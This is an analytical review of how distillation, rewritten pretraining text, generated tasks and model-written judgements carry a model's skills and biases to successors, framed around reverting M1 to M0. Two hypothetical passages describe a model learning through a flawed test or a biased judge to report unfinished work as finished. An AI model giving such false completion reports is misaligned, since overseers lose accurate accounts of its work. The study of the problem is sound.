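Researchers call the third step rejection sampling. If the teacher solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one correct trace in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 0.2 and n = 16, this is 0.97. The finished set can therefore include solutions to many problems that the teacher usually gets wrong. It can also include bad reasoning, because the checker tests only the answer. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time.

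DeepSeek used a version of this procedure to prepare the first training examples for R1. R1-Zero wrote several traces for each of a few thousand problems, and programs kept the readable ones with correct answers, rejecting any that repeated themselves or mixed languages. DeepSeek-V3 then rewrote the traces to make them easier to follow. A stored trace may therefore contain R1-Zero's reasoning in DeepSeek-V3's wording, so a label naming only one of them as the author would be misleading.

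### DeepSeek's students

DeepSeek trained its six student models on about 800,000 samples, the same set it had used to train its own base model partway through making R1. About 395,000 of the samples were on mathematics, 211,000 on programming, and 10,000 each on science and logic. The other 178,000 were general, such as writing tasks and factual questions. The samples average about 5,400 tokens each, so the whole set is about 4.3 billion tokens, or 17 gigabytes at four bytes per token. R1's 671 billion weights take up about 40 times as much space, even at one byte each.

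The students were versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. In the table below, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, most easier than those in AIME. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and Codeforces is a contest site that rates competitors on a scale like the one used in chess. The other columns give the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

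| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
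| Llama student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

The smallest student solved three times as many AIME problems as GPT-4o but did much worse than GPT-4o on the science questions and LiveCodeBench. Apparently a small model can learn how to work through competition mathematics more easily than it can acquire the knowledge needed for the science questions. The choice of starting model matters as well as its size, since the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beat a Llama student more than twice its size on AIME.

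Calculating the share of the gap to R1 that a student recovered requires its score before training, which DeepSeek's comparison leaves out. On AIME 2024, the starting score makes little difference for the 32-billion-parameter student. Its share would be 0.91 if it had started at 0 and 0.88 if it had started at 20. The starting score matters more on GPQA-Diamond, where the share would be 0.80 if the student had started at 25, the score expected from random guessing, and 0.65 if it had started at 45.

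Guo and colleagues also tested whether the students needed a teacher. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with large-scale RL, without R1's traces, and compared it with the student of the same size.

| 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on DeepSeek's samples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

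The SFT student learned from solutions found by a much larger model, whereas the RL model could learn only from problems it solved itself. One RL run doesn't show the most that RL could achieve at this size. Like the Qwen team's comparison of methods, this one leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, which a developer has already spent after a revert. A developer can also combine the two methods. DeepSeek didn't apply RL to its students because it wanted to isolate the effect of distillation, but it expected RL to improve them substantially.

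### Which choices of data matter

DeepSeek published its students' weights but not the 800,000 samples they were trained on. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) set out to build a public dataset of comparable quality, testing each step of the procedure separately in more than 1,000 experiments, most of them small. In a typical experiment, they produced 31,600 examples with one version of the procedure, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged its scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science.

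The source of the questions had a large effect on the student's performance. With the same teacher and number of examples, the average mathematics score was 58.8 for the best source of mathematics questions and 38.6 for a poor one. Questions written by people had no consistent advantage over those written by models. Using the best one or two sources worked better than mixing eight or sixteen, and selecting questions that a model had rated as difficult or answered at length also helped. A developer short of good questions could have the teacher answer each one 16 times, which enlarged the training set and markedly improved the student.

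Two of the results go against common practice. First, Guha and colleagues tried many ways of filtering answers and none gave a significant improvement, so the third step of the procedure may often be unnecessary. Second, traces from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, produced stronger students than traces from DeepSeek-R1, even though QwQ-32B scored lower on the relevant tests. QwQ-32B and the student come from the same family of models, which may have helped. If so, M1 should be an especially good teacher for M0.

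The final set has 1.2 million examples with traces by QwQ-32B. The student trained on it, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 per cent over twelve tests, compared with 42.9 for DeepSeek's student of the same size. Part of this lead may come from how the tests were run. Guha and colleagues measured DeepSeek's student at 33.2 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, where DeepSeek had reported 49.1. Their student scored 53.7, so its lead is about 20 points by their measurement of DeepSeek's student and about 5 by DeepSeek's. The two students also started from different Qwen models, so the data alone does not explain the difference between them.

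### A thousand examples

Other researchers got surprisingly good results from very small training sets. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with traces from a Google model. It scored 50 per cent on AIME 2024, and 57 per cent when the software made it keep reasoning past the point where it would have stopped. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on 800 carefully chosen examples and reached 63.3 per cent. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) used 17,000 traces and raised the model's score by 40 points, to 56.7 per cent.

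The following table sets these results beside the larger ones. The last four rows are successive models from the OpenThoughts project.

| Student | Training examples | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | none | 16.7 |
| *LIMO*, 32 billion | 800 | 63.3 |
| *s1*, 32 billion | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Li and colleagues, 32 billion | 17,000 | 56.7 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen student, 32 billion | 800,000 | 72.6 |
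| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3 |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3 |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0 |

The rows differ in teacher, choice of questions and number of examples, and one AIME problem is worth more than three points. But the difference between the two sizes of student is too large to be noise. The 32-billion-parameter student gained 47 points from 800 examples, while the 7-billion-parameter student scored 14.3 per cent after training on 17,000, so it gained at most 14.3 points. Guha and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on *LIMO*'s examples and on a later version of *s1*'s, and their own set did better.

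A thousand traces are probably too few to teach a model number theory or geometry. Ye and colleagues propose a more likely explanation, that the larger model had learned the mathematics in pretraining and only needed to be shown how to use it. A small change in a model's habits can have a large effect on its success with long problems. As an invented example, suppose a model solves a problem only if it checks its work at five points. If it checks with probability 0.2 at each point, it succeeds about three times in 10,000. If training raises the probability to 0.9, it succeeds in 59 per cent of attempts without having learned any new mathematics.

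Some of this latent skill may have come from other models. Guo and colleagues observed that the web pages used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek had not added any deliberately. They also believe that the pretraining data included a good deal of reasoning text, and that this helped the base model generate plausible solutions for RL to select from. A student that needs only 800 examples may therefore have already been trained on thousands of similar ones.

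These results mean that after a revert from M1 to M0, a small remnant of the generated corpus could restore much of M1's reasoning ability. A thousand traces of the length R1 writes come to about 9 million tokens, or 35 megabytes. A developer who wants to keep M1's way of reasoning out of M0 therefore can't rely on deleting most of the corpus. However, if M0 already has the skill, traces from an unrelated model might bring it out just as well, and the recovery would then owe little to M1 in particular.

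### The order of steps and their content

If a student mostly learns how to use knowledge it already has, errors in the traces should do little harm. Li and colleagues tested this by training the same starting model on different versions of their 17,000 traces, each damaged in a different way.

Li and colleagues trained models on traces with wrong final answers, traces with numbers replaced at random, and traces without words such as "wait" that often introduce a correction. These changes to the content of the steps had little effect on accuracy. The model trained on wrong answers was only 3.2 points less accurate than the one trained on correct solutions. Accuracy fell substantially when Li and colleagues deleted steps or shuffled their order, which broke the connections between steps.

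The result makes sense given the training loss. Random errors in the numbers have no pattern, so training on many traces doesn't push the student towards any particular wrong number. But traces tend to go from a plan to a calculation to a check, with each step using the result of the one before, and the student can learn this structure even if some of the results are false. It can then do the arithmetic correctly because it learned arithmetic in pretraining.

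This explanation also limits what the experiment proves. The student already knew most of the content of competition mathematics. False statements in traces about a new programming library or an unpublished chemical process would presumably have done more damage, because the student would have had no correct knowledge to rely on. Also, many traces with a wrong final answer consist mainly of sound steps with a slip near the end.

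Still, the finding agrees with that of Guha and colleagues, who gained nothing by filtering out bad answers. It also affects what a developer should count as part of C. A developer might delete M1's correct solutions but leave its failed rollouts in an old log because they seem useless. If wrong traces train a student nearly as well as right ones, that log holds much of the same capability.

### Tracing sentences to teacher or student

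None of these studies shows whether a trained student is following its teacher on a new problem or reverting to its earlier behavior. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines this question one sentence at a time. The researchers had a distilled student solve test problems, then had the teacher, the student before distillation and the distilled student each assign a probability to every token in the resulting text.

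To get one figure for a sentence, Liu and colleagues took the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

p(sentence) = exp(average of log p over its tokens)

A three-token sentence with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 would score 0.42. Averaging keeps long sentences from looking improbable just because they are long. It also lets us compare models that divide text into tokens differently.

Each sentence then has three scores, p_T from the teacher, p_S from the original student and p_D from the distilled student. Liu and colleagues classified it by the first of these rules that applied, where α and β are thresholds chosen from the data:

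- Shared: all three scores lie within α of one another.
- Teacher: p_T exceeds p_S by more than β.
- Student: p_S exceeds p_T by more than β.
- Boosted: p_T and p_S are close, but p_D differs from them. In practice it is usually higher, so distillation has made more frequent something that both models could already do.

If β is 0.1, a sentence that scores 0.7 with the teacher, 0.2 with the original student and 0.6 with the distilled student is labeled a teacher sentence. The label means the teacher was much more likely than the original student to write the sentence, but the original student might still have written it occasionally.

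Liu and colleagues applied the method to two of DeepSeek's distilled students, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and to the *LIMO* model. On AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond, teacher sentences and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 per cent of the text on average. Distillation therefore passed on habits of the teacher and strengthened habits the student already had, and both appeared on new problems.

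Teacher sentences were most common near the start of a trace, where the model analyses the question and plans its work, and were more common in correct answers than in wrong ones. Boosted sentences were less reliably linked to correct answers. In the *LIMO* model they were more frequent in the later parts of correct answers, but in the two smaller students they were more frequent in wrong answers. This fits the poor results of *LIMO*'s method with small models, because strengthening a model's latent habits helps only if those habits are good.

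These are correlations, and an easy problem could lead to both a correct answer and sentences the teacher would have written. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the training data by choosing, from several traces by the same teacher for the same problem, the one with the most teacher sentences. In four combinations of teacher and student, this raised average scores by 1.7 to 2.5 points over a random choice. Longer traces usually contain more teacher sentences, so some of the gain may be due to length. An older method, GRAPE, does the opposite and picks the traces to which the student assigns the highest probability. It did slightly better than a random choice in two of the four combinations and slightly worse in the other two.

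Nobody seems to have tried the method on a model and its own earlier checkpoint. If RL turned M0 into M1 mainly by making existing behaviors more frequent, M0 would already assign a fair probability to many of M1's sentences. Training M0 on M1's traces might then produce mostly boosted sentences, and an investigator looking for teacher sentences would underestimate how much of M1 the training had recovered.

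### Exact traces and what users see

Most companies do not show users the exact reasoning of their best models. Users see the answer, a summary of the reasoning, and the model's use of tools, such as commands it ran or files it opened. A developer's own logs may contain little more than this if an internal tool stored only what appeared on the screen. How much more useful the exact trace is than this visible record therefore matters to a developer reverting a model as well as to a competitor trying to copy one.

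OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, posted on 20 November 2026, describes a test of how much more cyber capability a student gains from a teacher's exact traces than from what a user would normally see. OpenAI started each training run from the same pretrained student and used SFT on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version trained on the exact traces and the other on the output a user would see.

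After SFT, the student trained on the exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity tests. The researchers then trained both students further with RL. According to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the student with the exact traces then stayed ahead only at the largest inference budget tested (the amount of computation a model may use while answering), and the other student did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports more loosely that the advantage persisted "at higher inference budgets" and does not mention the reversal at lower ones. Neither account gives benchmark scores, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

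OpenAI ran this study and has a commercial interest in its conclusion that hiding the exact reasoning can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The result after RL deserves some weight because it is less convenient for that argument. An independent study supports that result. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that after RL, data easily obtained from current commercial models improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden traces did.

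RL could plausibly narrow the gap because it needs only occasional successes to build on. A summary, a working program and a record of the commands that produced it may be enough for the student to succeed occasionally, and RL then develops the student's own reasoning. The exact traces may keep their advantage at the largest budget because they contain examples of very long reasoning, which helps only when the model has room for it.

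OpenAI's study compared exact traces with a rich visible record, so it doesn't show how a student would do with answers alone. But it suggests that deleting M1's reasoning while keeping its summaries, finished programs and tool logs doesn't remove most of what M1 could teach. If M0 trains on that material and then goes through RL, as it would in ordinary development, it may end up about as capable as if the traces had been kept, except on tasks where it can reason at great length.

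## Rewritten text, training tasks and judgements made by models

Besides reasoning traces, a developer stores other data from M1, which may include textbooks, rewritten web pages, programming problems, simulated workplaces and grades for other models' answers. The amount of M1's writing in this data does not reliably indicate how much of M1's skill the data can pass on. A trillion tokens of rewritten web pages may pass on very little, while a file of grades with no prose can change a model considerably.

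### Textbooks and rewritten web pages

Developers generate pretraining text in two ways. They can ask a model to write something new on a given topic, so that the facts come from the model, or give it a web page to rewrite in another form, so that the facts come from the page.

Microsoft's Phi models made the first method well known. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter programming model, on 6 billion tokens of selected web text and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. After four days of training on eight processors, phi-1 solved 50.6 per cent of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. For the next model, Microsoft added about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like material on common sense and general knowledge, generated from 20,000 chosen topics. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need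 II* (2023), other models generated all of this model's training data except 6 billion tokens of code.

NVIDIA used the second method on a much larger scale in *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens from web pages, including 1.9 trillion that a 12-billion-parameter model had rewritten. The model turned poor pages into clean prose in the style of Wikipedia, and good pages into questions and answers, condensed versions and lists of facts. Good pages are scarce, and a model learns less from each further pass over the same text, especially after the fourth.

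Su and colleagues measured the effect by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. Replacing the poor pages with rewritten versions raised the average score on ten tests from 52.5 to 54.0, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 48.2 to 47.1. Su and colleagues suspect that the rewriting introduced errors, but they did not check the facts in the rewritten text. In a second comparison, replacing four of the eight repetitions of the good pages with rewritten text raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7.

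The Chinese company Moonshot AI compared rewriting with repetition more directly in *Kimi K2* (2025). It trained an early checkpoint of its model on encyclopaedia text and then tested it on short factual questions. The model answered 23.8 per cent correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4 per cent after ten passes over a single rewritten version, and 28.9 per cent after one pass over each of ten rewritten versions. A model apparently learns a fact better from ten different wordings than from ten repetitions of the same one.

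### What a stronger generator adds

If M0 trains on web pages rewritten by M1, some of the improvement could come from M1's ability and some from tidier text. One way to separate the two is to have models of different strengths rewrite the same pages. If M1's ability matters, students trained on the stronger models' rewrites should perform better.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared rewriting models of different sizes as part of a study of more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Students trained on text rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than those trained on text rewritten by a 3-billion-parameter one. Using a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement, and in one of the two styles tested it made the students worse.

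Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found an even lower limit in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* In one comparison at the company Hugging Face, models from Google's Gemma 3 family rewrote web pages as mathematical word problems with solutions. Each student trained on about 21 billion tokens, half original web text and half rewritten. The table shows the students' average scores on twelve tests.

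| Student's parameters | Generator: 270 million | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2 billion | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9 billion | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2 billion | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The smallest generator is clearly too weak, but scores don't rise steadily beyond 1 billion parameters. The instructions to the generator mattered more. With the same 1-billion-parameter generator and 1.2-billion-parameter student, word problems scored 15.31 and passages of extracted knowledge scored 11.81. Niklaus and colleagues found one exception to the pattern for generator size, a prompt to reason and plan before rewriting. With that prompt, a 4-billion-parameter generator scored 14.58 and a 1-billion-parameter one scored 13.72.

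DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, reports similar results in *BeyondWeb* (2025). It had four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters rewrite the same pages with the same prompt. The model with the lowest benchmark score, 59.6 per cent, produced the best student, and the model with the highest, 66.6 per cent, produced the second best. All four students scored within a point of one another.

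Rewriting can help even when the generator is no larger than the student. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned more from a small collection of documents when another model of that size had rephrased them, and the same was true at 8 billion parameters. Since the generator can do little that the student could not, most of the gain must come from how the text is presented.

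Test scores may also overstate what the student has learned from rewritten text, because, as Niklaus and colleagues warn, such text can resemble the tests. Their table format adds a question and answer to every page, and raised the score on a reading-comprehension test by 18.7 points. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of an everyday scene, training on the same format gave a score of 7.66, compared with 9.25 for ordinary web text. *BeyondWeb* tests the effect of format without any generated text. Raising the share of human-written conversational pages from under 4 per cent to 50 per cent improved the average score by 0.9 points. DatologyAI's full rewriting method gained 4.9 points in a similar experiment, so a match in format probably explains only a small part of that gain.

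There is only weak evidence that newly written textbooks carry more of the generator's knowledge than rewritten text does. DatologyAI compared Cosmopedia, a public collection of textbooks, stories and blog posts written by a large open model, with one-paragraph summaries of web pages written by a smaller model. Students scored 47.1 per cent with Cosmopedia, 46.7 with the summaries and 45.5 with no generated text. Much of the textbooks' benefit may therefore come from packing known facts into fewer words. Kang and colleagues found that textbook text on its own was clearly worse than unfiltered web text.

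These experiments used small students and general tests on subjects that the web covers well. They can't show what would happen if M1 wrote a textbook explaining techniques it had discovered through RL. The generator's strength should matter a great deal in that case, because no web page explains those techniques. Microsoft has also shown that a student trained on written material can surpass its teacher. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, whereas phi-4 beat GPT-4 at answering science and mathematics questions. They credit their data-generation and post-training methods.

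After a revert, web pages that M1 only rewrote are therefore among the least valuable parts of C, and a developer can replace them cheaply. Hugging Face generated 486 billion tokens with a 1.7-billion-parameter model in about 14,700 GPU hours. At that rate, replacing as much synthetic text as Nemotron-CC contains would take about 57,000 GPU hours, which a large company can easily afford.

### Tasks that a program can check

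For RL on mathematics, a question and its answer may be enough. To train an agent, which is a model that uses software tools, the developer also needs an environment with working tools, data for them to act on, and a record of what the agent has changed.

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a system that builds such environments from nothing more than the name of a field, such as flight booking. An invented example shows the steps:

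1. A model writes the tools. One searches for flights and returns a flight number, a second books a seat on a given flight, and a third cancels an existing booking.
2. The system draws a graph of how the tools depend on one another. Booking requires a flight number, which the search tool supplies. Cancelling requires a booking to exist.
3. The system picks a path through the graph, such as search, book, cancel, book again. Because every step is on the graph, the task cannot call for a tool that doesn't exist.
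4. A model phrases the path as a customer's request.
5. After an attempt, a program inspects the bookings and gives a reward if the right passenger has a seat on the right flight.

NVIDIA uses a similar idea to make research questions. The system in *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) follows a chain of linked facts in the database Wikidata, then disguises the names so that a solver has to search for each link. From 50,000 starting points, it produced 24,000 questions and about 7,000 valid records of a model answering them, with about 12 tool calls each. NVIDIA used these records for SFT. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026), from other developers, turns ordinary prose directly into examples of tool use, without starting from a list of tools.

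A model can write tasks that it cannot solve, because it can start from the answer. To set the problem "find the two prime factors of 2,021,027", a model only needs to multiply 1,009 by 2,003. The solver has to factor the number, which is much harder, and a checker can multiply the proposed factors to verify the answer. The same is true of the disguised chain of facts, where the system that wrote the question already has the answer.

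RL on generated tasks can produce a student better than the model that wrote them, because a program scores the student's result and the writer's own solution, if it had one, doesn't affect the reward. The student can use any method that passes, including one the writer would never have found. In SFT, by contrast, the student learns to predict the teacher's text, including its mistakes. How much the student improves through RL depends on how accurate the check is and how often the student happens to find a solution that works.

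The argument is sound, but the results reported for generated environments do not always test it. In *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage describes generating tasks at three levels of difficulty, from using a single tool to long jobs in which the agent has to recover when something goes wrong. For such tasks, Upstage trained its model only on simulated records, without RL, and the model scored 60 points on Tau²-Bench, which tests conversations with customers that require tools. That is a good result for imitation, but testing the stronger claim would require training a student by RL on the tasks and comparing it with the model that wrote them.

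Difficulty is a constant problem with generated tasks, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. Many RL methods have the student attempt each task several times and learn from the difference between good and bad attempts. If every attempt gets the same score, the student learns nothing. For a student that succeeds with probability p, the chance that k attempts include both a success and a failure is

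1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

With eight attempts, this is 0.99 at p = 0.5 but 0.08 at p = 0.01. Tasks that M1 solved half the time could therefore be almost useless to M0 at first. The developer would do better to start with tasks from early in M1's training, or to train M0 on some of M1's traces until it can occasionally solve the harder ones. Some systems also generate data aimed at the current model's weaknesses, as *ASTRA* (2026) describes for LoopTool. Data made this way for M1 would fit M0 less well.

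M0 can relearn M1's skills by training in a stored environment, but the developer has to pay for the RL again. This training can also reproduce M1's faults. If M1 learned to report unfinished work as finished because a badly written test accepted such reports, the same test will reward M0 for doing so. A search of C for M1's false reports would miss the test, because the test may be a few lines of ordinary code.

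### Judgements that outlast the judge

A judgement can be even smaller than a test. A preference label records which of two answers was preferred, which takes a single bit, so a million labels would fit into 125 kilobytes, not counting the answers.

A reward model trained on such labels gives each answer a number, r. Training adjusts these numbers until their differences predict the judge's choices:

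probability that the judge prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

loss = −log(probability given to the judge's actual choice)

Suppose M1 acts as the judge and has a mild bias. When it compares two equally good reports, one claiming that a task is complete and one mentioning a remaining problem, it picks the first in 70 per cent of cases. The loss is lowest when the formula gives 0.7, which requires the first report to score log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the second. The reward model then has M1's bias in its weights, and will still score the first kind of report higher even if the developer deletes M1 and the labels.

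RL can make the bias much stronger than it was in the judge. Developers usually add a penalty, with a weight β, for moving away from the starting model. With this penalty, the model that gets the best total score gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × exp(r / β)

If M0 starts by writing both kinds of report equally often and β is 0.2, the difference of 0.85 multiplies the odds by exp(4.25), or about 70. M0 would then claim completion in 98.6 per cent of such reports, although M1 preferred the claim in only 70 per cent of pairs. Real training moves towards this limit but usually stops well before it.

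Judgements can carry ability as well as bias. M0 occasionally solves a problem that it usually gets wrong, and a judge that can recognize the correct solutions can select an excellent training set entirely from M0's own writing. A reward model trained on the judge's labels can later do part of this selection, though it is less reliable on answers unlike those the judge labelled.

Some judges score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Moonshot AI trained *Kimi K2* with both checkable rewards and scores that the model gave its own answers using rubrics. A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model because a person can read it, but the scores still depend on which judge applies it. If M0 replaces M1 as the judge, a criterion such as "the report is complete" may produce different scores, while stored scores will still reflect M1's judgements.

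The best-documented case of a judge's standard passing to another model comes from the filtering of web pages. Having a large model read every page on the web would be too expensive, so Su and colleagues had two large models rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They used each model's ratings to train a small classifier, which could then rate the rest of the web cheaply. Every later dataset selected with these classifiers depends on the large models' ratings, even though the large models are no longer used in the process.

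FineWeb-Edu, another classifier of this kind, learned from ratings by Meta's Llama 3. Su and colleagues left it out of their final selection because those ratings posed a licensing problem, so at least one developer has traced a filter back to the model whose ratings trained it. Hugging Face used the same classifier in its 2026 experiments, two years after Llama 3 came out. Student models trained on pages it rated 4 or 5 scored 11.82, and those trained on pages it rated 0 or 1 scored 8.83. Llama 3 contributed to this three-point difference only by supplying the standard for choosing pages, not by writing any of the text.

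### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which models contributed to a new one. European Union law now requires some disclosure, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (29 July 2026) shows how much a frontier developer reveals.

OpenAI states that it trained GPT-5.5 on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, and that the training data included synthetic text, images, video and audio. It generated the synthetic data with its own general-purpose models, "including GPT-5.4". Where suitable data was scarce, it also used specialized internal models and models from other companies, none of which it names. These models may have produced examples for reasoning, coding, following instructions and safety, among other purposes.

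The form has ranges for the total quantity of text but no field for the synthetic part, so the summary doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 wrote a thousandth of the training text or a third of it. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5, like GPT-6 Astra, is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model. Even so, some of GPT-5.4's influence would remain in GPT-5.5 if OpenAI withdrew the older model.

Two other routes are harder to see. OpenAI may train on users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their privacy settings. These conversations contain replies from earlier models, and the summary doesn't make clear whether those replies were used in training. The form also has a question about which models generated data, but none about which ones graded or selected it, so a model used only as a judge could easily go unmentioned.

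NVIDIA's technical reports are more specific than OpenAI's summary, although they are a different kind of document. *Nemotron-CC* breaks down its synthetic tokens by prompt, and the largest category is questions and answers, at 499.5 billion tokens. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports that Microsoft's Phi-4 generated its mathematical dialogues and that Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B translated other material into fifteen languages.

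Even when developers name the model that generated their training data, they identify only the most recent step. Microsoft describes GPT-4 as Phi-4's teacher, so some of GPT-4's influence may have reached NVIDIA's model through Phi-4's dialogues. To list everything M1 influenced, a developer would have to trace such chains through other companies' models as well as its own.

### Model collapse

If models keep learning from other models' text, errors might build up until the text is worthless. Shumailov and colleagues named this danger model collapse in 2023, and their 2024 paper in *Nature* made it widely known. They considered a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before.

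The basic cause is that every training set is a finite sample. If a fact appears in one document in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 documents has a 37% chance of missing it. The next model then can't learn the fact, and if its output replaces all the earlier data, no later model can recover it. Rare material disappears first, and the text becomes more uniform with each generation.

In practice, developers keep the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that collapse does not happen at all if synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data. Some earlier researchers had thought that real data only delayed it.

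A simple case shows why. Suppose each "model" is just an estimate of an average, computed from its training data, and each generation produces a new sample of n values centred on its own estimate. The first estimate, from real data, has some random error, whose variance we can call 1. If each new sample replaces the old one, every generation adds a fresh error of the same size, and after G generations the variance is G. If the samples accumulate, the newest is only one of G, so its error counts for only 1/G and adds 1/G² to the variance. The total is then

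1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Variance if new data replaces old | Variance if data accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (real data only) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

The title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) refers to this limit. The paper also cites an older result by Awan and Cai that a statistical estimate made from synthetic data alone typically has twice the variance of one made from the real data. This agrees with the second row.

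Not everyone accepts that accumulation solves the problem. According to *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), the damage persists in any mixture unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and it is generally worse in larger models. The disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse, as *Position* (2025) shows by comparing the competing claims. In the example above, accumulating synthetic samples keeps the variance from growing without limit but leaves it at 1.63, whereas a hundred samples of real data would have reduced it to 0.01. Synthetic data can therefore be harmless compared with the starting point and still be much worse than an equal amount of real data.

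Work from 2026 has not overturned either finding. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, for normally distributed data, the minimum damage under full replacement at first grows with the square of the number of generations. Ten generations would therefore do at least about a hundred times the minimum damage of one. This result changes if even 1 per cent of the data is real. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) likewise treats collapse as inevitable with synthetic data alone and recommends accumulating real data or keeping its share high.

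Reverting and then training on C is a single generation. M0 learned from its original pretraining data, and M1's output is added to that data, so errors cannot compound. The most relevant large experiment is by Kang and colleagues, who also trained each model only once on synthetic data. They found no sign of degradation with rewritten web pages. At larger data budgets, models trained on one part rewritten text and two parts ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on unfiltered web text, which is easy to improve on. Textbook-style data showed the kind of damage the theory predicts, mainly in small training runs.

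The theory also assumes that each model learns from an unfiltered sample of the previous model's output. Much of C may be filtered, and a checker that discards M1's wrong solutions adds information that M1 did not have.

Loss of variety is a more realistic concern for a corpus used once. Niklaus and colleagues compared two generators of the same size, Qwen 3 and SmolLM2, on the word-problem format. Of 1,000 texts checked from each, all of Qwen 3's had a separate problem and solution, while only 68 per cent of SmolLM2's had a complete solution. Students trained on SmolLM2's texts still performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 texts by Qwen 3 began with the same word, and Niklaus and colleagues think this sameness gave Qwen 3's students less to learn.

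Mixing in original text helps, but the best proportion depends on the goal. Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human writing and got the best results with about 30 per cent rewritten text. Niklaus and colleagues tested models on benchmark questions and found that 60 to 80 per cent worked best. A developer who cares mostly about M1's benchmark scores could therefore use a mixture that makes M0 worse at predicting ordinary prose.

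The risk grows if the developer repeats the process. Suppose M0, after training on C, writes the corpus for its successor, and the developer later reverts that successor too and keeps its data. Each such round adds another generation. C may also contain text by models older than M1, so the developer should count those generations too. The cheapest protection is to keep the original human-written data and label it as human-written.

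## Where students fall short of their teachers

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such students in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and found that they had learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge. Such students had seemed close to ChatGPT before this stricter testing, and the developers of one, Vicuna, had claimed that it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality.

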